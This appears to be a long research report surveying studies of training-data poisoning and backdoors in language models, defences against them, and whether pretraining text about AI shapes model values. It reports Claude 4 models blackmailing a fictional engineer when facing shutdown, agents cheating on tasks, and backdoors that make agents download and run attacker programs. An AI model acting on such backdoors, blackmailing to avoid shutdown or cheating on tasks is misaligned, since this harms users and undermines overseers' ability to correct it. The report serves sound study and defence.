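Text corpora are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl stores the page itself, so buying its address later doesn't change the archived copy. But many text corpora include Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken in those minutes keeps the bad edit permanently. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of English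 Wikipedia in this way. They calculate that this would be up to 0.27 percent of the training data for OLMo, an open model.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already bought addresses to poison two of the datasets. They found only one suspicious address, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

### Count or share?

Until recently, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it needed. That was reassuring for developers of large models, because 0.1 percent of 18 trillion tokens is 18 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

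The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more text. At the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents, planted at random positions, that were meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

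With 100 planted documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, when a rise of 50 is already enough to make the text noticeably worse. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
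| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the share of planted text had been decisive, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many planted documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a switch from English to German. Shares between 0.1 and 5 percent gave similar results once the model had trained on the same number of planted examples. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a chat model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

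One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. If so, the count would stay constant only while the two effects balance, and nobody knows whether they do at much larger scales. In a run the size of Marin's, 420,000 planted tokens would be about one token in 43 million, roughly 70 times more dilute than in the largest model tested. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and the team didn't test whether it survives post-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

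Even so, the result is a problem for any standard that sets a maximum percentage of bad documents. In Marin's starting corpus, 250 documents would be about one in 75 million, too few for almost any percentage limit to catch or for random sampling to find.

### Backdoors that survive post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether behaviours planted during pretraining persist after supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of which were planted. Three of the four planted behaviours survived: producing gibberish after a trigger, revealing the private instructions in a prompt, and preferring one product or false fact over its alternative. The gibberish backdoor still worked when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were planted.

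Safety training removed the fourth behaviour, which was complying with harmful requests after a trigger. The trigger still changed the models' replies, often making them incoherent. The models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, so this result may not hold for more capable ones.

A year of progress on AI agents means planted text can now do more harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a command that downloads and executes a program of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with planted text again making up 0.1 percent of the data. Clean post-training, which included fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, then turned each model into an agent that works by typing commands.

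The experiments used two kinds of trigger: a type of file path that can appear naturally in a user's own request, and a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The table shows how often the final agents produced the harmful command when the more effective of two types of document was planted.

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
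|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7 percent figure applies to an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success, while 50.9 percent is the better estimate for a user who makes a single request. With the rare string, the successes were concentrated in certain requests. If every request had the same 1.8 percent chance per attempt, about 44 percent of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5 percent did.

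Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on five general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3 percent. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. A developer who judged a corpus only by the resulting model's scores would have rated the poisoned and clean corpora about equally.

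The results also varied a lot between training runs. For the file path trigger at 1.7 billion parameters, three runs gave 24.4 to 83.5 percent. The attack also used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that 0.0005 percent of the corpus was 2,500 documents, so the full dose of 0.1 percent was about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, a single 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 1.4 percent of requests containing the rare string, compared with 20.0 percent for the corresponding model at the full dose. So the number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on the behaviour, and 250 shouldn't be treated as a universal threshold.

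### Why did planted preferences fade in larger models?

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They planted preferences that needed no trigger, such as for Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped.

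After pretraining with 0.1 percent planted text, models of every size showed a preference 19 to 21 percentage points above that of a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this gap to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest. With only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, a remaining gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

The different ways of counting success don't explain the disagreement, because Hu and colleagues' single-attempt rates also rose with model size. The amount of planted text doesn't explain it either. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text, so their largest model trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as their smallest, but it still kept less of the preference.

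A more likely explanation is that a trigger protects a behaviour from later training. The clean fine-tuning data contain no examples with the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the model learned. A preference between two companies, by contrast, affects answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning changes how the model answers those. Larger models may also learn the new style of answering more thoroughly.

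Zhang, Rando and colleagues' results make this explanation less certain. Their planted preferences had no trigger either, yet they persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Their harmful-request backdoor had a trigger and didn't persist. The three teams used different planted text and fine-tuning data, and either could matter as much as the trigger. A direct test would be to plant a triggered command and an untriggered preference in the same models and give them the same post-training.

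### Does planted text reach a corpus?

Most of these experiments added the planted text directly to the training data, after filtering. A real attacker has to get it through the whole curation pipeline. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a planted web page comment would get through. They replaced existing comments in archived pages with planted ones, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the open pipeline behind the Dolma 3 corpus.

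Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 percent had a comment section. The text extractor kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments on those pages. The filters then kept 5.5 percent of the pages that remained. Together,

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13 percent of the pages crawled. To get 250 planted documents into the corpus, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them. Most of those attempts would fail simply because the page has no comments, so an attacker who looked for comment sections first would need far fewer.

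The estimate is too high in one respect, because some comment sections require an account. In the team's breakdown by platform, only about 23 percent of pages with comments accepted them without one. If those are the only pages an attacker can use, the overall chance falls to about 0.03 percent. Spam filters and moderators would lower it further.

The 0.13 percent is not directly comparable to the 0.1 percent of planted tokens in the training experiments. It is a share of all the pages crawled, and the filters discard most of those, so the share of documents in the finished corpus could be larger. But the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, a small part of a typical page. The estimate is more useful for comparing routes into the corpus. For example, the team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, so buying advertisements would be a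 poor way to plant text.

Some people are already trying to spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Poison Fountain generates faulty text and code for website owners to give to AI crawlers. Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time.

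The team collected 2,000 outputs from Poison Fountain, and three people checked a sample of 322. They found errors in 66.5 percent of the code documents, such as broken logic or misuse of a real programming library. When the team ran the code through the public pipeline behind the StarCoder2 coding model, 93.6 percent of it passed, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary GitHub code. The error rate in the code that passed was 65.2 percent, almost the same as before filtering.

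Results for Poison Fountain's text varied much more. The DCLM pipeline kept 0.1 percent of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0 percent and C4's kept 50.8 percent. The filters selected text by the kind of document, not by its errors. DCLM's pipeline also kept only 0.2 percent of genuine technical documentation, which much of the planted text resembles.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites that serve such output, all run by the tools' own developers. The team also searched two earlier crawls in FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page from Nepenthes. So this material does reach public corpora, but the amount found is tiny.

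It isn't known whether the 564 documents would create a backdoor, though there are more than twice as many as one needs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train any models on the output, and it isn't known to contain a consistent trigger. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, so its mistakes may mostly behave like the scattered errors that models tolerate fairly well. The high pass rate for its code also applies only if someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's data come from. More worryingly, planted text from three published attacks that are known to work passed the pipelines at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the matching clean text.

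### When clean data strengthens the poison

If the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the corpus, adding clean data doesn't help much, and in some cases it makes things worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 planted examples. Each example was a request from a user named Michael and a list of numbers, containing no German, written by a copy of the same model that had been instructed to answer in German.

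A model fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists from requests with other names or no name, the model answered Michael in German 72.0 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on the planted examples alone had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

Their explanation is that the planted examples are ambiguous. The task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the model can link German to either one. It tends to choose the task, which is much more prominent, and the link then has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only thing that sets the planted examples apart. In a simple regression model of this process, the fraction of the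 behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversation is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula gives about 3 percent for 5,000 planted examples alone, and 76 percent after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task. If the clean data are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and adding more does not change the result.

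The experiments broadly support this. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, as did removing the names. About 500 planted examples were needed even with 100,000 clean ones. The effect also appeared in an image classifier and, more weakly, in a model that learned to cheat on tasks, where the rate of harmful replies under a particular instruction rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent.

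Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and didn't test pretraining. A pretraining corpus always has plenty of clean text, so the finding matters mostly for how developers check data. Suppose a developer trains a small model on one supplier's dataset, sees nothing wrong, and approves the dataset. It could still create a backdoor when mixed with similar data from other suppliers. Source-by-source checks, like those in the Chinese standards, have the same weakness.

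### Defences and what they cost

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups defences by when they act. Before training, a developer can look for and remove suspicious examples. Defences during or after training need access to the model's internals, and those that act after training also need a small set of data known to be clean.

The easiest defences protect data collection. A dataset that consists of links can include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now do this. But checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. The team counted about 175 million changed images in LAION-400M within months of its release, and found no malicious ones among the domains it sampled. For Wikipedia, the team suggests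 taking articles in random order, or waiting until trusted editors have had time to undo bad edits. Waiting makes the snapshot slightly older, which seems a minor drawback, but neither measure helps if no editor notices the bad edit.

Developers could also remove comments, filter them separately from the rest of the page, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post, as Graf and colleagues suggest. Since only 3.4 percent of the pages had comments, removing them all would discard little text overall, but it would lose many useful questions and answers. Website owners could require an account to comment, but that puts the burden on people who gain nothing from cleaner training data.

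Rewriting pages with a language model removes some attacks almost completely. In Graf and colleagues' test, planted gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents and a trigger for harmful replies in 6.7 percent. But claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 percent, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting a whole corpus also takes a lot of computation and can introduce new mistakes.

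Filters built to detect poison have a mixed record. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that caught 98.4 percent of planted examples on average and wrongly removed 5.4 percent of clean ones. If a filter catches a share $r$ of planted documents, an attacker must plant $1/(1-r)$ times as many. At a 98.4 percent detection rate, that is about 62 times, so getting 250 documents past the filter would take roughly 15,600. Losing 5.4 percent of the clean data is a minor drawback for a pipeline that already discards most of what it receives. However, the filter failed against some attackers who adapted to it, and its detection rate may not hold for plain text.

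General-purpose filters did much worse on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on 100 planted examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most configurations found none of the planted examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. Planted text made up about 2 percent of that dataset and would be far rarer in a pretraining corpus, which would lower the filters' precision further.

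Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers test their own defences by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several doses, and checking which ones still work at the end. This costs little and tests the complete training process. Its main limitation is that a real attacker may choose a behaviour that lasts longer than the harmless ones.

Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's actions before they run. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work whatever the trigger is, and they also protect against mistakes unrelated to poisoning. However, they make the agent slower and less useful, especially if people have to approve many steps. They also don't stop planted preferences, since a chatbot that recommends one aircraft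 maker over another takes no action that anyone could block.

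## Do values learned from the corpus survive later training?

Text can also shape how a model behaves even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. The web contains many stories about computers that turn on their makers, and many technical articles on how an AI system might deceive its developers. A model pretrained on this text may learn that AI systems tend to lie or resist being switched off, and may do the same once its developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. A misaligned model acts against what its developers intended.

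*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls the starting tendency an alignment prior. This is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a model draws from, before post-training, when a prompt tells it to play a particular character. A model can have different priors for "an AI assistant" and "a nurse" because the corpus describes them differently.

Two earlier projects tried to influence values during pretraining. Korbak and colleagues (2023) used control sequences, which are markers that label text as desirable or undesirable. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rephrase harmful text and put it in context. Both methods let the model learn from bad text but change how that text is presented. Neither isolated the effect of text about AI, which Tice and colleagues set out to measure.

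### Four versions of one corpus

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in what their training data contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model had the natural amount of text about AI.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This was about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and repeats of other documents filled the gap.
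- The third model had the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens.
- The fourth had the unfiltered text plus the same amount of text about AI systems behaving well.

The added documents were written in formats such as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. Each described an AI facing a risky decision and explained why the AI chose one action over another.

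The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. The team asked every question in eight formats because the wording and the order of the options can easily change small models' answers.

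The team had generated thousands of matching documents for each of 2,671 questions. On these questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, the filtered model 31 percent, the model with added bad examples 51 percent and the model with added good examples 9 percent. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. On those, the unfiltered model and the model with added bad examples both chose the misaligned action 40 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the filtered model and 6 percent for the model with added good examples. The effect of the good examples therefore carried over to new questions, but the effect of the bad ones didn't.

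### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The team also trained versions for which it introduced the added documents only during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions.

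| Training data | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Bad examples after midtraining | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
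| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Good examples after midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

Most of the benefit of the good examples survived. With the simpler prompt, the lead over the unfiltered model shrank only from about 36 percentage points to 29. But this post-training was a weak test, since it barely improved the unfiltered model. About 150,000 of the training conversations were about safety, but they mostly dealt with harmful requests and toxic language, while the evaluation questions were about deception and power-seeking. The post-training also didn't include reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training at the biggest companies.

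Bad examples produced a stranger result. The model that had them throughout pretraining was the most misaligned of the original four before post-training, but afterwards it was much better aligned than the unfiltered model. The model that got the bad examples late ended up worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to bad conduct makes it easier for later training to target. That can't fully explain the result, because the first model's misalignment had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still getting the same share of bad documents. The team has no explanation for the drop, and it trained each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

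Developers can evidently get a low score on this test without the added documents. OLMo-2, an open model of about the same size trained without them, made misaligned choices 8 percent of the time with the longer prompt. OLMo-2 is a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't show which part of its training lowered the rate.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Korbak, who led the 2023 work on control sequences, has since tried the same documents on a much stronger model with colleagues at OpenAI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three runs that started from a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. One run trained on 230,000 of the good documents, about 340 million tokens, another trained on the same number of bad ones, and the third skipped this stage.

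All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The team left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on good documents scored best and the one trained on bad documents scored worst, as expected. All three models scored much better than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In seven tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on good and bad documents usually did about equally well, though the good documents led to less blackmail and the bad ones led to better answers on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model worked as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the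 three averages were not significantly different.

Even the model trained on documents in which AI behaves badly did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on no such documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in them behaves, and so help reinforcement learning teach good conduct. Another possibility is that the documents teach a model to recognise when it is being tested. If so, good scores after this kind of training, including those in Tice and colleagues' study, would partly reflect better test-taking.

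### Anthropic's documents about Claude

Anthropic got more encouraging results with different documents. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests where they were about to be shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

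To change those expectations, the team used language models to help write two kinds of text. The first discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The second was fiction that showed AI systems behaving admirably and explained how they reach their decisions. The stories were not about blackmail, and many just described difficult conversations with users. After training on a large set of both, then ordinary chat fine-tuning, a model's blackmail rate was 19 percent, down from 65 percent.

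Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the improvement would last. They prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and trained all four further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage through the end of reinforcement learning.

### Why the results differ

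| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini | Claude models in the Haiku and Sonnet classes |
| Added text | AI systems choosing well or badly in risky situations | The same documents | Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories |
| When added | Throughout pretraining, or late | After pretraining | After pretraining |
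| Later training | Fine-tuning and preference training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning, with no safety training | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks | Agent scenarios such as blackmail, and broader audits |
| Did the effect last? | Yes | Only on the two-option questions | Yes |

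The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Tice and colleagues. OpenAI reproduced Tice and colleagues' result using their documents and questions, but did not find it on tests that looked less like the documents. Tice and colleagues think the resemblance between their documents and questions may be the main reason the documents worked better than other text they tried. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) makes the 4,174 questions open-ended, which removes the artificial choice between two options but keeps the situations that the documents were modelled on.

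The amount of added text is a weaker explanation. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, not far below the 500 million that worked for Tice and colleagues late in training. OpenAI's model had probably seen far more pretraining text than theirs, which would dilute the added documents, and the company says it may have used too few. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in a production-sized model with only 14 million tokens of stories.

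Anthropic's documents were very unlike the blackmail scenario, so resemblance to the test can't explain its result. The documents did describe a named character and explain its reasons. It is easy to see why a model that learns what Claude values, and is later addressed as Claude, would apply the lesson to itself, and much less clear why it would do so with a news report about some other AI's decision.

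The results with fiction fit this explanation. Tice and colleagues had little success with 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. Most of that text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories included more of the AI's thoughts, and a larger model may also be better at drawing general lessons from fiction.

The later training also differed, which limits what Anthropic's experiment shows. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. An effect that survives the first kind of training could still fade under the second, which companies now do on a very large scale. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

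It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's gain came from the documents' message. In OpenAI's chat tests, documents about badly behaved AI systems helped about as much as documents about good ones. Prominence alone probably can't explain a fall from 65 to 19 percent, but training a second Claude model on documents with the opposite message would settle the question. Another useful test would be to put a model trained on Anthropic's documents through OpenAI's reasoning training.

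### When toxic text helps

Tice and colleagues' odd result with bad examples has a precedent. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on the fairly clean C4 corpus plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They varied the 4chan share from zero to 25 percent while keeping the amount of clean text constant.

As expected, adding 4chan posts to the pretraining data made the models more toxic at first. On Toxigen, a test scored from 0 to 100 where lower is better, a model with 10 percent 4chan text scored 50 and a model with none scored 41. Preference training reversed the order, and the model with 4chan text fell to 27 while the model without it fell to 39. A model with 20 percent 4chan text scored 29 after preference training, so the benefit had started to shrink. The pattern was the same after supervised fine-tuning,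 but the differences were under 2 points.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so some of them must overlap. If the unit vector $v_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$, its entanglement with other concepts is

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

which is 0 when the direction is independent of all the others and 1 when it coincides with one of them. In a toy network, the entanglement of a rare feature dropped as the training data included more examples of it. A model that has read very little toxic text may therefore represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as some harmless concept, and an attempt to suppress one will damage the other.

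A second experiment supports this account. The team reduced toxicity with steering, which shifts a model's internal activations during text generation. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score to 16 with little loss of general ability. The clean model needed strong steering to reach 20, which made its predictions of ordinary text noticeably worse.

The experiment counts against judging a corpus by how little unpleasant text it contains, because the corpus with the least produced a worse model after preference training. But it doesn't show that developers should add abuse to their corpora. The models were tiny, and toxicity is unusually easy to recognise from a few words. Adding abuse also makes the pretrained model more toxic for anyone who uses it directly or removes its later training.

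### Does post-training dominate?

Some researchers doubt that the corpus has much effect on a model's final values. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes scenarios in which AI systems turn against people, and critics have warned that such writing could help bring the outcome about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's values. Science fiction is full of murderous robots, yet Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be. It also seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the web do not have. Chatbots' bad habits, such as flattering users, usually come from what post-training rewarded.

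The post also cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment led by Hu. Training Claude on invented documents about its own cheating made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter more as it takes up a growing share of computation, although it admits that this share may not match post-training's influence over values.

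A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that a model may return to characters it learned in pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. Claude 4's blackmail looks like an example. Two other findings show that post-training can leave gaps, but not that models fall back on pretraining there, because these models had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), further training on harmless conversations made such models look better on standard tests, but they still misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar case from 2025, in which the model became safe in chats but stayed misaligned as an agent.

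OpenAI's agent tests are evidence against the view that models fall back on their pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. The tested models had no safety training, so on that view the good and bad documents should have made a large difference, but OpenAI detected none. Either the reasoning training had replaced the expectations learned in pretraining, or 340 million tokens of stories about other AI systems hadn't changed those expectations much.

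Anthropic's paper also gives good evidence that post-training is powerful. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Misconduct in three agent scenarios fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Training directly on similar scenarios took 85 million tokens to get the same result, and examples that showed good behaviour without much reasoning only reduced the rate to 15 percent. A small amount of well-chosen post-training data therefore closed the gap that had let the old expectations affect the model's behaviour.

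On balance, post-training has more influence than the corpus in the situations it covers, and good fine-tuning data can generalize beyond its examples. The corpus matters most in the situations post-training doesn't cover. Nobody can list every situation an AI agent will meet, so a better corpus is worth having, but no experiment so far shows that it can make up for careless post-training.

### Removing bad text or adding good text

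Removing text makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because adding harmless text doesn't erase a recipe, but for values the evidence favours adding good examples. Before post-training, adding them reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models far more than filtering out text about AI did, and doing both reduced those choices to 4 percent. After post-training, filtering made little further difference to a model trained with good examples, and with some prompts the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

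The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering. The team wrote the good documents to match many of the test questions but did not tailor the filter to them. The filter also removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, so the experiment provides little evidence about removing only the bad. The model with good examples throughout averaged 45 percent on seven general benchmarks, compared with 48 for the filtered model and 49 for the unfiltered one. With one run per version, some of that difference may be noise.

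Filtering also has drawbacks. A model that has read almost nothing about AI systems in risky situations lacks good examples to follow as well as bad ones. Before post-training, the filtered model gave more answers typical of manipulative and callous people on a personality test than the unfiltered model did, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was closer to guessing. Filtering also removes the technical literature on AI safety from the corpus. Tice and colleagues would still filter some of it, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use these to work out when someone is watching.

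Harmful influence can also be hard to see in any single document. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned, mostly by using fiction and role-play. Claude could practise against the screen, which web authors can't do. But *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that examples can misalign a model even when each one is appropriate in its original setting, and concludes that checking examples one at a time may not be enough. Both studies concern fine-tuning, not pretraining.

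A limit on negative writing about AI would therefore be a poor quality standard for a corpus. It would remove useful text and miss some harmful text, and good examples seem to provide the same benefit anyway. Developers have better reason to add documents that explain good conduct, then test the finished model on tasks that don't resemble those documents. They should also compare it with a model trained on documents with the opposite message, as OpenAI did.

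### Who chooses the values?

Anyone who adds good text to a corpus has to decide what counts as good. Tice and colleagues call the choice of values an important open problem and leave it outside their study, but their test already reflects a choice. In the question about designing a successor, the aligned answer is to follow the developers' official specification, even at the expense of the AI's own preferences. Many people would agree with that for an AI built by a careful company, but fewer would if the developer were a repressive government, and the same documents could be rewritten to teach loyalty to anyone.

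At present the developer decides which values a model is taught. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that Anthropic wrote, and OpenAI measures its models against its own Model Spec. The title of *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that other groups can use the same technique for values they choose. Some values, such as not blackmailing people, are hardly controversial, but users disagree about how much weight an assistant should give to the interests of animals. Most of them would never know that someone had settled the question before post-training began.

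A developer who adds nothing to the corpus is still choosing which values it contains, because the web has its own mix of attitudes and every filter changes that mix. China's data standards, for example, already require developers to limit text that conflicts with "socialist core values". Added documents at least have an identifiable author, and a developer can publish them with the principles behind them. People could read them all only if the set were small enough. One person working full-time could read the 12,000 stories that Anthropic added in one experiment, about 30 million tokens, in roughly nine months. At the same pace, the good examples that Tice and colleagues spread through the whole of training would take about 140 years.

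## What outsiders can check: contamination audits

Outsiders can rarely read a developer's corpus, but they can look for signs that it contains benchmark questions and answers, whose exact wording is public. This benchmark contamination inflates a model's scores, because the model may remember answers that it couldn't have worked out. It also distorts the choice of data, since most builders judge a corpus by the scores of models trained on it, and a corpus that contains the test will look better than it is.

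Even a small leak of benchmark answers can affect comparisons between corpora. If a model would get a share $a$ of the questions right without help, and it has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of them, its score rises by about $c(1-a)$. Darwin-CC's average benchmark score was 1.71 points above DCLM's, a gap that memorising 3 percent of the answers would produce. Nothing suggests that a leak caused this gap, but builders often choose between corpora based on differences this small.

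Marin's mixing method could amplify a leak, because its regression favours groups of documents that raise benchmark scores. Held warns that even the portion of an open dataset labelled as training data may contain the test questions of an existing benchmark.

### Searching the corpus for copied questions

Anyone who has the corpus can search it for test questions. Marin's search for 13 matching words in a row catches exact copies but can easily miss a copy with one changed word. A 20-word question contains eight runs of 13 words, and all eight include the middle six words, so changing any one of those six prevents a match.

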